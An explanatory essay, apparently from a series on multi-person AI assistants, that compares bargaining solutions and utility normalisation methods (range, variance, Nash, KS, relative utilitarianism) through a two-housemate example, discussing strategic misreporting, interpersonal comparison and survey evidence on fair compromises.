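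The choice of baseline can even override a large difference in credence. Suppose someone gives 99% credence to one theory and 1% to another, and the two theories rank a pair of options in opposite orders. Suppose also that, on the minor theory, the baseline is exactly as bad as the worse option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula still selects the minor theory's better option with certainty if, on the main theory, the baseline is more than 99 times as far below the worse option as the worse option is below the better one.

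For Ana and Ben, using the worst Pareto optimal outcomes leaves W out and puts the baseline at (0, 0), whatever Ben can impose. But Ben can still shift the baseline in his favour by lying. In X, he gets his favourite and Ana suffers as badly as under W. X isn't Pareto optimal, because B is just as good for Ben and better for Ana. If Ben claims to like X slightly more than B, X becomes Pareto optimal, Ana's baseline falls to −9, and the Nash solution is B for certain. The same lie works if a randomly chosen person decides when talks fail, because X is then Ben's reported favourite. Moral theories can't lie about their rankings, so a baseline that is good enough for them may not be good enough for people.

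An assistant could refuse to count any preference for an outcome that badly harms someone else, or demand evidence that such a preference is real. Either policy might work well in a household, but both require a judgement about Ben that the bargaining formula doesn't supply.

With three people, even an honest baseline without threats can rule out a stable agreement. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players who each act for themselves get 5, 5 and 15. The third gets 15 only because she benefits from what the other two do separately. If the first two cooperate with each other, they can get 8 each, but the third then gets 5. No outcome gives the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15. Any agreement that gives the third player at least her baseline of 15 therefore leaves at least one of the first two with less than the 8 they could each get by leaving and cooperating with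 each other.

Treutlein suggests a lower baseline, the best each player can do when the others may form any groups they like but don't make threats. This is 5 for each of the three players. When each player's actions contribute separately to everyone's utility, there is always an outcome that gives every player at least their baseline and that no group would want to leave. The Nash solution doesn't always choose such an outcome. Here it gives the players 7, 7 and 11, although the first two could get 8 each without the third.

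### When a sum leaves someone worse off than no deal

Relative utilitarianism has no disagreement point, so it doesn't reward Ben for being able to impose W. W would still distort Ana's scale if the assistant listed it as an option. But without a disagreement point, the rule can choose an outcome that leaves one party worse off than if there were no agreement.

Treutlein shows this for variance normalisation, which scales each utility function so that its variance over a given distribution of options is one. Each of two players chooses between two actions:

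| Outcome | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Both act for themselves | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first player switches | −1 | 3 |
| Only the second player switches | −3 | −1 |
| Both switch | −4 | 2 |

If all four outcomes are equally likely, the two players' utilities have the same variance, so normalising by variance doesn't change their relative weights. The sum is highest when only the first player switches. He loses 1, the second player gains 3, and the second player has nothing to offer in return. Scaling each player's utilities from worst to best gives the same answer, because both span 4 units.

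Treutlein concludes that a compromise should be chosen directly from the gains its outcomes give everyone, rather than as a by-product of normalisation. This is convincing when people can walk away. Treutlein studies cooperation between agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate, but whose similar reasoning makes each one's choice evidence about the others', and nobody can force such agents to take part. The conclusion is less convincing for a parent choosing between two children, who may rightly ask one of them to give up a little so that the other gains a lot.

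Ana and Ben's case is somewhere in between. M gives Ben 0.3, but a coin toss for control of the assistant would give him 0.5, so he has a reason to prefer the coin toss to a relative utilitarian assistant. The designer could first discard every outcome that someone finds worse than disagreement and then add up the scaled utilities, as Peitler and Schlag recommend for bargaining. This would protect Ben, but it would again require a baseline.

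In the forum discussion about an AI for humanity, one participant suggested that the AI could leave some people worse off, provided nobody can predict who they will be. Someone replied that this would have to be unpredictable even to people who fully understood how the AI works. Otherwise, people would have an incentive to study the design and try to stop the project if they found they would lose.

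### Exaggeration under a sum

Ben can also get his 0.5 by lying instead of leaving. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* identifies declaring larger numbers as an easy way to manipulate a plain sum. Scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 prevents this, but Ben can still misreport how much he values the options between his worst and his best.

Suppose Ben reports M as worth 0 instead of 0.3. The total for M falls from 1.2 to 0.9, so A and B tie for the highest total at 1 each. If the assistant breaks the tie with a coin toss, Ben's expected utility rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and Ana's falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

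Ana can retaliate by reporting M as 1. All three policies then tie at 1, and if the assistant picks one at random, Ana gets 0.63 and Ben gets 0.43. Neither can do better by changing what they say about M. Both would prefer the Nash lottery, which gives Ana 0.64 and Ben 0.50.

These reports use only 0 and 1, so they are approval ballots. The same tends to happen in larger range-voting elections. Suppose Ana is one of many voters and expects a result worth about 0.6 to her. Each point she gives to an option she values above 0.6 makes a better result slightly more likely, so she might as well give it the maximum. Likewise, she gives 0 to every option she values below 0.6. If everyone votes this way, range voting becomes approval voting and loses most of the information about strength of preference.

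Even if an assistant could detect lies, people would still gain by actually coming to see things in black and white. Alignment researchers have compared this with political outrage.

Variance normalisation is supposed to discourage exaggeration, because pushing scores to the extremes raises their variance, so the assistant shrinks them all when it rescales. It works against Ben's crude lie. The totals below treat A, M and B as equally likely.

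| Policy | Ben reports M as 0.3 (honest) | Ben reports M as 0 | Ben reports M as 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.22 | **2.22** | 2.22 |
| M | **2.72** | 2.00 | 2.22 |
| B | 2.39 | 2.12 | 2.22 |

If Ben reports M as 0, A now wins, which is the worst result for him. But he gains by reporting M as 0.1, as the last column shows. His reported preferences are then the exact opposite of Ana's, so they cancel out and all three policies tie. A random choice among the three is worth 0.43 to him, compared with 0.3 if he reports honestly.

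He can do this only because he knows what Ana will report. The claim that variance normalisation is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody gains by lying, depends on everyone having the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is. To see why honesty might then be best, suppose Ben is one of many voters, all options are equally likely to win, and each point he adds to an option raises its chances by the same small amount. Among reports with the same variance, his best is the one that correlates most strongly with his true utilities, which is the truthful one. But if he thinks only M and B have a real chance, he will want to use his limited variance to widen the gap between those two.

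The voting theorist Jameson Quinn has warned against relying on this property, though we know his reasons only second-hand, from a researcher who admits to not having followed all of them. One is that voters' beliefs about an election differ a great deal in practice, and variance-based methods then encourage an especially bad kind of strategic voting. Another is that a voting method should be judged by how good its results are for people, which being strategy-proof doesn't guarantee. The researcher came away thinking that range normalisation is probably better in practice, because it degenerates into approval voting, which is a fairly good system. Quinn himself suggested 3-2-1 voting, in which voters rate each candidate as good, OK or bad. That might suit an election, but it doesn't give an assistant a scale for adding up utilities.

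### Playing down the compromise

The Nash and KS solutions don't depend on the units in which people report their utilities, so Ben can't gain by multiplying his by a constant. He can still gain by understating M, as long as he doesn't understate it too much. The table shows his true expected utility under each rule when Ana reports honestly.

| What Ben reports for M | Relative utilitarianism | Nash | KS |
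|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (honest) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Just above 0.1 | 0.30 | **0.61** | **0.61** |
| 0 | **0.50** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As Ben reports a lower utility for M, the bargaining rules give B a higher probability to compensate him. Once his reported utility falls below 0.1, M appears worse than some lottery between A and B. The assistant then drops M and tosses a coin between A and B, so Ben loses what he had gained. In this case, he gains less by lying under KS (0.05) than under Nash (0.11) or relative utilitarianism (0.20).

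Ana can gain in the same way under KS. If she reports M as just above 0.7 instead of 0.9, her true utility rises from 0.56 to 0.64. But if both of them understate M like this, the assistant drops M and they get 0.5 each, which is less than either would get if both were honest.

Under Nash, Ana can't gain by understating M's value to her, but she can gain by exaggerating how much she dislikes B. If she claims that B is worth −1.2 to her, much worse than D, the assistant chooses M for certain and she gets 0.9. Car buyers use the same tactic when they pretend they would happily leave without the car.

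Ben's lie about M misstates his attitude to risk. By reporting just above 0.1 instead of 0.3, he claims that he would give up M for a gamble on B at much worse odds. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a person gains when the other is more risk averse, which suggests why the lie helps Ben. In the divided dollar example, Ben got 33 cents under Nash and 38 under KS when his utility was the square root of his share. If he claims to value every cent equally, as Ana does, he gets 50 cents under both rules.

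This is because a cautious person values the first few cents much more than the later ones, so both rules treat him as largely satisfied with a small share. If Ben hides his caution, he appears to have a lot still to gain. But claiming to *love* risk would hurt him, because the assistant would then toss a coin for the whole dollar, which is worth 0.5 to him, while 50 cents for certain is worth 0.71.

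Relative utilitarianism rewards a different lie about money. Ben can claim that almost all the value of a dollar to him lies in the first 99 cents, and that he values each of those cents equally. Each one then adds slightly more to his score than it would to Ana's, so the assistant gives him 99 cents. Ana can protect herself by claiming that she cares only about her first 50 cents. Each of those cents then adds twice as much to her score as before, and Ben cannot take them from her with any cautious-looking report. If he makes the same claim, they split the dollar evenly, and neither can do better by changing their claim.

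*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) analyses what happens when two people dividing several goods both lie strategically. Each reports a utility function, which must be increasing and not risk-loving, and a bargaining rule then decides the division. Sobel proved that, for a class of rules including Nash and KS, the equilibrium outcomes include every division that a market would reach if both people had the same budget and neither could ask for more of a good than exists. These market outcomes depend on people's *true* preferences, even though the reports are false. Twenty years later, Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* proved the same for relative utilitarianism with any number of people, and gave conditions under which these are the only equilibrium outcomes when nobody randomises their report.

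For a single dollar, the equal-budget market gives each person 50 cents, as in the examples above. So three rules that give different divisions when people are honest can all lead to the same division if everyone lies well enough. That division is fairly attractive, since nobody prefers what another person bought with the same budget. But an equilibrium requires people to anticipate one another's lies. The theorems are also about dividing goods, and Ana and Ben have none to trade when they choose between A, M and B.

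People who care about others can also lose by being honest. Suppose Ana's true utility is her old one plus half of Ben's, so that A, M and B are worth 1, 1.05 and 0.5 to her. If she reports this, the Nash solution chooses M with a probability of only 26%, because she now seems quite content with B. Her true utility, which includes her concern for Ben, is then 0.64. It would be 0.89 if she hid that concern and reported her old utilities.

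Alignment researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. One argues that a rule shouldn't punish people for being altruistic, and worries about the incentives if it does. Another replies that someone who cares about the group already gets part of what she wants when the others are satisfied, so it is right to give her own wishes less weight. That reply is reasonable if the assistant already knows what Ana cares about, but it doesn't give her a reason to tell the assistant.

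## Does an equal range give people an equal say?

When the assistant adds up Ana's and Ben's utilities on the 0–1 scale, it treats Ana's getting A as exactly as important as Ben's getting B. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord separate three claims that someone might make by using such a scale:

- Ana at her best really is as well off as Ben at his, and the same goes for their worst outcomes.
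- One of them may care more than the other, but it would be unfair to let that decide the matter.
- There is no fact about who cares more, so the assistant needs a convention before it can decide anything.

Evidence that Ana feels things more strongly than Ben would refute a claim about how well off they are, but not a claim about fairness.

People's choices between gambles can't show that they are equally well off when each gets their favourite outcome. Rossi (2006), in *Two platitudes about interpersonal comparisons*, points out that two people can both have a utility of 0.5 for something even if one wants her favourite ten times as intensely as the other wants his. Rossi takes an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which two children, Adam and Eve, must share one can of soup. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive, while Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup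 and indifferent to chowder. With only two soups, a 0–1 scale gives each child's favourite 1 and the other soup 0, so the soups tie. But the children agree to have the chowder, because both can see that Adam cares more.

Rossi doubts that their agreement reveals a fact. We can collect more evidence, such as how each child has reacted to soup before. But to infer strengths of preference from those reactions, we must assume that people who are alike in every observable way are also alike inside, and no observation can test that assumption. A theory on which Adam's and Eve's preferences are comparable in strength also explains no more of their behaviour than a theory on which they aren't. Adam and Eve may therefore be mistaken in believing that they share a common scale.

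### Hausman's argument

In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that one popular theory of welfare leaves us no choice of scale. According to the preference-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that the world is as she prefers it to be, whatever she feels about it. Hausman took this literally:

1. A utility records only how high an outcome stands in a person's preferences. It doesn't measure an amount of anything, such as pleasure, that one person could have more of than another.
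2. If we know only the order of someone's preferences, we can compare people at the very top or bottom and nobody in between. We can't count the outcomes above and below, because any way of dividing the world into outcomes is arbitrary, and once we allow lotteries there are infinitely many of them.
3. If a person also has preferences over gambles that satisfy expected utility theory, and has a best and a worst outcome, then the gambles fix every distance in between.
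4. At her best outcome her preferences are completely satisfied, and at her worst they are not satisfied at all. To say that Ana at her best is still better off than Ben at his, we would have to appeal to something other than preferences.
5. The only possible comparison therefore puts everyone's best outcome at 1 and everyone's worst at 0.

Isbell and Segal defended the same scale as a fair way to treat people, but Hausman's argument has no premise about fairness. His scale also covers everything a person has ever conceived of, while theirs can be limited to a list of options.

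Hausman thought that the 0–1 scale's verdicts about who is better off were plainly wrong, and he concluded that welfare can't be the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, breaks the argument into three theses: the scale is the only way to compare preferences, the scale is unfair, and a conception of well-being that allows no ethically acceptable comparisons is untenable. Weintraub rejects Hausman's case for the first thesis and adds that the third, if true, would also undermine other plausible conceptions of the good.

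Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, gives a case where Hausman's scale produces a result that is hard to accept. Two people are each living the life they would choose above all others, but one is depressed and the other is happy. On the scale, they are equally well off. Sevilla argues that economists can't defend this result by claiming that nobody's best choice could leave him depressed. That is a claim about what goes on in a person's mind, and economists turned to choices because they had given up on comparing minds.

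### Modest wants and monstrous ones

Suppose Ana and Ben both have unheated rooms and there is one heater. A heated room is the best life Ben can imagine, so it gets 1 on his scale, and his unheated room gets 0.5. Ana dreams of becoming a concert pianist, so that gets 1 on her scale. Her unheated room gets 0.35, and the same room with a heater gets 0.40.

If everyone is equally well off in their best outcome, then Ben beside his heater is doing as well as Ana on the concert stage, which is hard to believe. The resulting decisions are odd too. An assistant that adds utilities gives the heater to Ben, since he gains 0.5 and Ana would gain only 0.05. An assistant that helps whoever has the lower score gives it to Ana. Neither decision depends on how cold Ana and Ben are. Ana's ambition lowers both her score and the weight of her ordinary wants, as her wish about the number of stars did.

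Hausman accepted that people who are good at imagining bliss end up worse off on his scale, and he blamed the preference theory for it. Someone who defends the scale as a fair procedure can't blame that theory as easily, and has to explain why Ana should miss out on a heater because of her dream. The defender's best answer is probably to leave such dreams off the list of outcomes, but then she needs a rule for deciding which outcomes belong on it.

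Robert Nozick's utility monster is a better case for the 0–1 scale. The monster would get nearly everything under a plain sum, but on the 0–1 scale its whole range is 1, like everyone else's. On Hausman's reading, utility measures only how far preferences are satisfied, so the monster has no extra utility at all.

But the cap also limits strong claims that are true. In the painkiller case, Ben was in agony and Ana had a headache. If the only options are "I get the pill" and "I don't", each of them scores 1 for getting it, and the calculation leaves out how much worse Ben's pain is, just as it left out the size of the monster's appetite. A longer list of outcomes helps, because severe pain then takes up more of Ben's range than a headache takes up of Ana's, but only to the extent that Ben's worst and best outcomes are similar in importance to Ana's.

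### Other scales with the same symmetry

Even someone who wants to treat people equally may ask why they should equalise the range. Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli both thought this choice arbitrary. Sen wrote in 1970 that "there are other systems with comparable symmetry", and one of his examples was the unit-sum convention, under which the assistant picked B instead of M. Sepielli, writing about moral theories, asked why we should equalise the gap between worst and best rather than the gap between average and best.

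Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree. They propose to judge scales by what they call the principle of equal say: moral theories in which we have equal confidence should have equal influence over what we decide. The candidates differ in what they make equal for everybody:

- **Range:** the gap between the worst option and the best.
- **Mean–max:** the gap between the average option and the best.
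- **Mean–min:** the gap between the worst option and the average. With a fixed number of options, this is Sen's unit-sum scale in another form.
- **Variance:** the average squared distance of an option from the person's mean.
- **Mean absolute difference:** the average gap between two options picked at random.

Variance takes the most arithmetic. Treat A, M and B as equally likely, and start with Ana:

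1. Her mean utility is (1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.633.
2. Her three utilities differ from it by 0.367, 0.267 and −0.633. The mean of the squares of these numbers is 0.202, which is her variance.
3. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, here 0.450. Dividing by it turns her utilities into 2.22, 2.00 and 0.

Ben's variance is 0.176 and his standard deviation 0.419, so his utilities become 0, 0.72 and 2.39. Adding these to Ana's gives the same totals as when Ben reported honestly: 2.22 for A, 2.72 for M and 2.39 for B.

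We make the variances equal by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, not their variance. If we had written Ana's utilities ten times as large, her variance would have been a hundred times as large, and dividing by it would have left her with a tenth of her proper weight.

The table compares the five scales. In the last column, M is worth only 0.1 to Ben, so his preferences are the exact reverse of Ana's.

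| What the scale makes equal | Ana's weight, with Ben's at 1 | Choice | Choice if Ben's preferences are the reverse of Ana's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | M | tie |
| Variance | 0.93 | M | tie |
| Mean absolute difference | 1 | M | tie |
| Mean–max | 1.55 | M | A |
| Mean–min | 0.68 | B | B |

(The range and the mean absolute difference always agree when there are three equally likely options, because the three gaps between them add up to twice the range.)

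The last column shows why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject Sen's and Sepielli's alternatives. When two people want exactly opposite things, an even-handed scale should favour neither. Mean–max favours whoever likes most of the options and dislikes a few, and mean–min favours the other person. This answers part of Sen's charge, because these alternatives are less symmetrical than they look. It doesn't yet give a reason to choose between range and variance.

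### Sophie and the murderer at the door

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of Sophie, who is unsure which of two moral theories is true. She gives 99% credence to a form of utilitarianism on which nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

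Suppose the family has four members, and that a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good. The utilitarian range is then 20 billion lives, and we can work out what range scaling tells her to do:

1. According to the absolutist theory, acts fall into two groups, permissible and wrong. Lying takes Sophie from 1 to 0, a loss of 1.
2. According to the utilitarian theory, saving four lives gains 4 out of 20 billion, or 0.0000000002.
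3. Weighted by her credence, lying costs 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and gains about 0.0000000002.

So Sophie must tell the truth unless lying would save about 200 million people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that she would have to tell the truth even with 0.000001% credence in the absolutist theory, and they find this incredible. The problem arises because range scaling uses only the two ends of each theory's scale. Almost every act in the absolutist theory lies at one of those ends, whereas nearly everything Sophie will do lies close to the middle of the utilitarian scale.

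Variance normalisation reduces the imbalance. Utilities bunched at two ends have a large standard deviation relative to their range, so dividing by it shrinks them more than it shrinks a set with a few extreme outliers, whose standard deviation is small relative to its range. How much this helps Sophie depends on how common the outliers are. Suppose half of all the acts she might face involve lying, which gives the absolutist theory a standard deviation of 0.5. She should then lie to save four people only if the utilitarian theory's standard deviation is below about 200 lives. But if even one option in a million reaches a limit of ten billion lives, the standard deviation rises to ten million lives, because the calculation squares each option's distance from the mean. Sophie should lie only if such options are rarer than about one in 2.5 quadrillion.

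With the mean absolute difference, which doesn't square the differences, they need only be rarer than about one in a hundred million. So the argument against range scaling is strong, but it supports variance in particular much less than it first appears to.

With people too, equal ranges don't guarantee equal influence on everyday decisions. Suppose Ben cares only that nobody brings meat into the kitchen, so a policy scores 1 for him if it keeps meat out and 0 if it doesn't. Ana's scale runs from losing the house in a fire to inheriting a mansion, and whether she can cook a steak changes her score by only 0.001. Ben then outweighs Ana and 998 others like her, so he gets his way whenever the subject comes up, even though he receives no special treatment.

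It is less clear that this is a mistake. In Sophie's case we can appeal to her own near-certainty that she ought to lie, but nobody is 99% certain that Ana is right about steak. For all the assistant knows, Ben's rule is a religious duty that he would give up a mansion to keep, in which case perhaps his wishes about the kitchen should prevail. The point about influence still applies, but we can't be as confident about which answer is absurd.

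In another respect, the principle of equal say suits people better than theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If Kantianism loses every time, no one has a complaint, and if it implies that a decision is unimportant, we should presumably represent it that way. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say is any guide to how theories truly compare. A housemate who loses every time does have a complaint, so fairness is relevant when we combine people's utilities.

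Equal influence doesn't guarantee that someone will ever win, though. On the 0–1 scale, Ben had the same weight as each of the hundred people who shared Ana's preferences, and he still got nothing.

### Two arguments for variance

In addition to Sophie's case, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two mathematical definitions of equal say and show that the most natural version of each leads to normalising by variance.

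The first uses geometry. Someone who finds all the options equally good has no influence on a sum, whatever her weight. So we can measure a person's say by how far her utilities are from complete indifference. Plot Ana's as a point in space, with one axis for each policy: (1, 0.9, 0). The points at which all three numbers are equal form a line, and the nearest point on it to Ana's is (0.633, 0.633, 0.633), her mean repeated three times. The distance between the two points is

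√(0.367² + 0.267² + 0.633²) = 0.779

which is her standard deviation multiplied by √3. With any number of options n, the distance is √n times the standard deviation. (Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that the two are equal, which is off by this factor, but it is the same for everyone and so changes nothing.) Giving everyone the same distance from indifference therefore means giving everyone the same variance.

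The result depends on using straight-line distance. Adding up the differences along each axis would instead equalise the mean absolute distance from the person's median option, and counting only the largest difference along any one axis would equalise the range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice. They like it because it treats every direction in the space alike, but concede that this may be a matter of mathematical taste.

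The other definition comes from voting theory, where a voter's power is her chance of casting the deciding vote when we know nothing about how others will vote. Suppose we know nothing about what the rest of the household wants, and we give Ana slightly more weight.

1. The extra weight can change the ranking of two policies only if their totals were almost tied.
2. The larger the gap between the two policies on Ana's scale, the wider the near-ties she can tip. Her chance of being decisive is proportional to the gap.
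3. If we want everyone to have the same chance of being decisive, we equalise the average gap, which is the mean absolute difference.
4. But being decisive also matters more to Ana when the gap is large. Her expected benefit is the chance multiplied by the gap, so it is proportional to the gap squared.
5. The average squared gap between two randomly picked options is twice the variance. Equal expected benefits therefore require equal variances.

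Ana's squared gaps add up to 0.01 + 0.81 + 1 = 1.82, and Ben's to 0.09 + 0.49 + 1 = 1.58. To make the two sums equal, we multiply Ana's utilities by √(1.58/1.82) = 0.93, which is her weight in the table.

This argument is elegant but circular. Comparing Ana's expected benefit with Ben's requires a common scale, and the proof uses the scale that the method itself sets up. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge this, and require only that the scale used to measure benefits match the one the method produces. They prove that variance normalisation is the only method that equalises people's expected benefits when those benefits are measured on its own scale. If someone already doubted that Ana's normalised utilities track how much she cares, the proof gives them no new reason to believe it. The version based only on the chance of being decisive doesn't multiply that chance by a benefit, and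 it favours the mean absolute difference.

Both definitions also require a distribution, a list of options with a probability for each. If the list contains only A, M and B, the assistant chooses M whatever the probabilities, provided none is zero, because Ana's weight stays between 7/9 and 3 times Ben's. Now add W, the outcome worth −9 to Ana and 0 to Ben. If its probability is above about 0.1%, and the other three share the rest equally, Ana's standard deviation grows so much that the assistant switches to B. This is better than range scaling over the same list, where W changes the choice however unlikely it is. But the designer must know whether a disaster comes up once in five hundred options or once in five thousand, and Ana and Ben may well disagree about that.

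### Armstrong's tests

Armstrong worked on these scales with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord and came to a different verdict. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* he wrote that the work had in a sense failed, because no method was clearly better than the others in every way. All of them violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, and people can gain by lying under any of them. He then compared the methods on three tests that some of them pass.

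| If this happens, does the scale stay the same? | Range | Mean–max | Mean–min | Variance | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's preferences turn upside down | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| The list contains the same policy twice | yes | no | no | no | no |
| The assistant can respond to information nobody cares about | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

If the assistant's list contains B three times under slightly different names, Ben's average utility rises towards his maximum. Mean–max then stretches his scale, and the choice moves from M to B. A designer could prevent this by having the copies share one policy's probability, but only if she notices that they are copies.

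For the last test, suppose the assistant makes one choice a day between two options. Ana cares only about what it does on odd days, and Ben only about even days. A policy specifies what to do on each kind of day. If all policies are equally likely, Ana's and Ben's utilities have the same variance. Then requests on odd days start arriving in either blue or black ink, equally often. Nobody cares about the colour, but a policy can now depend on it. Many of the new policies please Ana under one colour but not the other, which moves her utilities towards the middle of her range. Their variance halves, so variance normalisation raises her weight by 41%. Her range doesn't change, because her best and worst policies give her the same utilities as before.

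Armstrong considered this a big worry, since the world has more such details than any designer can list. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad version, which avoids the problem in this example because it averages the variances of separate decisions instead of taking the variance over whole policies. Splitting odd days into blue and black ones doesn't change that average.

Range scaling passes every test in the table. Armstrong called it the dumbest of the methods and was surprised at how well it did, but he didn't favour it because he saw no reason why the worst possible outcome should matter and suspected that it invites extortion. He found mean–max the most appealing. An agent with one goal tries to move the world from what a random policy would produce to the best it can achieve, and mean–max scales utilities so that this distance is equal for everyone.

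The method's weakness is its use of the random policy, which includes things no sensible person would do and changes whenever a copy of a policy is added to the list. Armstrong (2019), in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, therefore replaced it with a random dictator, a lottery that picks one person and follows her favourite policy. Each person's weight is then 1 divided by the gap between the utility of her best outcome and her expected utility from the lottery. The lottery is worth 0.5 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben, their weights are equal, and M wins.

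Armstrong himself noticed that the random-dictator scale counts a majority twice, once in the lottery and again in the sum. Suppose a third person moves in who wants exactly what Ana wants. The lottery now picks A two times out of three, so Ana and her ally each expect 0.67 from it and Ben expects 0.33. Their gaps are each 1/3 and his is 2/3, so each of them counts twice as much as Ben. Adding utilities on the 0–1 scale gives M, by 2.1 to 2, but adding them on the random-dictator scale gives A.

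A commenter on the earlier post points out that range is harder for an assistant to measure than variance. To find a person's range, the assistant has to search for her best and worst policies, which may be impossible when there are too many, and an adversary could exploit the search. Variance can be estimated from a random sample. Fifty questions about randomly chosen options would give a usable estimate of Ana's variance, but they might easily miss the outcome she dreads most. If that outcome is as bad as W, missing it would make the variance estimate unreliable too.

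### Anchors outside the range

All these scales start from a list of options. We could instead choose something that we think should count the same for everyone, and stretch each person's scale until it does. The result then depends heavily on which anchor we choose. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with total utilitarianism and average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average well-being. If we scale the two theories to agree about worlds with one inhabitant, then in a world of billions the total view outweighs the average view on nearly every question about population size, even for someone who thinks the total view is probably false. If we scale them to agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, the average view outweighs the total view on nearly everything.

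An anchor therefore needs a moral reason, and the poverty line that Fleurbaey and Zuber use has one. When Ana and the cautious Ben divided a dollar, Ben got 25 cents because we scaled from worst to best. To scale by the poverty line instead, suppose a person needs 40 cents to stay out of poverty. We stretch Ben's scale so that his fortieth cent counts for as much as one of Ana's. His earlier cents then count for more than hers and his later ones for less, so the sum of their utilities is highest when Ben has 40 cents and Ana has 60.

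If everyone is risk averse, a dollar for anybody below the poverty line counts for more than a dollar for anybody above it. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that this keeps everyone out of poverty when there is enough money to do so, and that otherwise nobody ends up above the line. The philosopher Matthew Adler instead sets each person's utility to 0 at the worst outcome and 1 at the poverty line. Fleurbaey and Zuber object that, on this scale, a very cautious person just below the line can have a weaker claim to a dollar than a bolder person just above it.

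The proposal relies on a good we can measure in the same way for everybody. That is reasonable for income, although someone with a costly illness may need more money to reach the same standard of living. A, M and B have no poverty line.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask what could serve as an anchor in general. They start from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 complaint that there seems to be no "outside thing" against which two people could both measure their utilities. They define such a thing as a family of changes to the world, described without mentioning anyone's preferences. These changes give people a common unit if t units of change always raise everyone's utility by t. When everyone's utility is an amount of money plus the value of their other goods, the change is to give each person another dollar.

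Even without money, Ana and Ben have a common unit on the 0–1 scales. In any lottery that gives A, M, B and D some chance each, moving 1 percentage point of probability from D to A and another from D to B raises Ana's utility and Ben's by 0.01 each, whatever the starting probabilities.

Unfortunately, the test doesn't settle how to scale Ana's utilities. If we multiply them by 10, they still pass, but with a different change, which moves 0.1% from D to A and 1% from D to B. In some situations no scale passes. For example, if the only possible outcomes are lotteries between A and B, nothing can help Ana without harming Ben.

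Caradonna and Raines show that Harsanyi's weighted sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash product all add up utilities measured in a common unit, and differ only in the unit they use. For the Nash product, the unit is a change that raises everybody's gain over D by the same percentage, because multiplying gains is equivalent to adding their logarithms. If a society's preferences over lotteries are varied enough, every common unit belongs to one of these methods or to a simple combination of them. Once the unit is fixed, a planner who compares only gains and losses, and otherwise meets Arrow's conditions, must add up people's utilities in that unit.

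They don't claim that the resulting numbers measure how people feel, and they say that choosing among the units requires further economic or moral considerations. Ana and Ben could supply those themselves, for instance by agreeing that a free evening should count the same for both. Suppose a free evening is worth 0.1 on Ana's 0–1 scale and 0.05 on Ben's. Making evenings equal gives Ana half Ben's weight, and the assistant picks B. Whether that is fair depends on why evenings matter more to her. If she simply enjoys them more, she may have little to complain about. If she works two jobs and hardly ever has a free evening, she gets less of a say because she has so little free time.

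## Which compromise do people judge fair?

In experiments on sharing, most people reject the option with the highest total if it leaves somebody with almost nothing. When everyone's share is measured in the same visible unit, such as cents or milligrams of a vitamin, people often make the shares equal.

### Sum or product

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to imagine that their local health department wanted advice. Three groups of 33 people would each be affected by three proposals, which might make medical visits cheaper, shorten waits or journeys, or add years of life. Participants picked the "best compromise". In one scenario the choice came down to these two proposals, with the third far behind on either measure:

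| Saving per visit | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal proposal | $1 | $101 | $101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Equal proposal | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | **132,651** |

To find such clashes, Moore and colleagues generated every scenario in which each outcome is 1, 51 or 101. In 162 of the 19,657 scenarios, the proposal with the highest sum differed from the one with the highest product, and the survey used 18 of these. Some participants saw a bar chart, in which the proposal with the highest sum covers the largest area. Others saw three-dimensional boxes, in which the proposal with the highest product has the largest volume. A third group saw both charts, and a fourth saw only the text. Each condition had 102 participants, who together gave 216 answers to the clashes.

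| Aid | People choosing the product's proposal | People choosing the sum's proposal | People choosing the shared favourite when the rules agree | GPT-4 choosing the product's proposal | GPT-4 choosing the shared favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% | 83% | 45% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% | 93% | 65% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% | 90% | 45% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% | 88% | 40% |

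Participants clearly favoured the product in every condition, even when their chart drew attention to the sum. Those without a chart may have struggled with the numbers, since only 42% found the proposal that both rules recommend, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The pattern held in a second set of scenarios with outcomes drawn at random from 1 to 101. All participants were online workers in the United States, and only 646 of 3,239 candidates had passed the chart-reading test.

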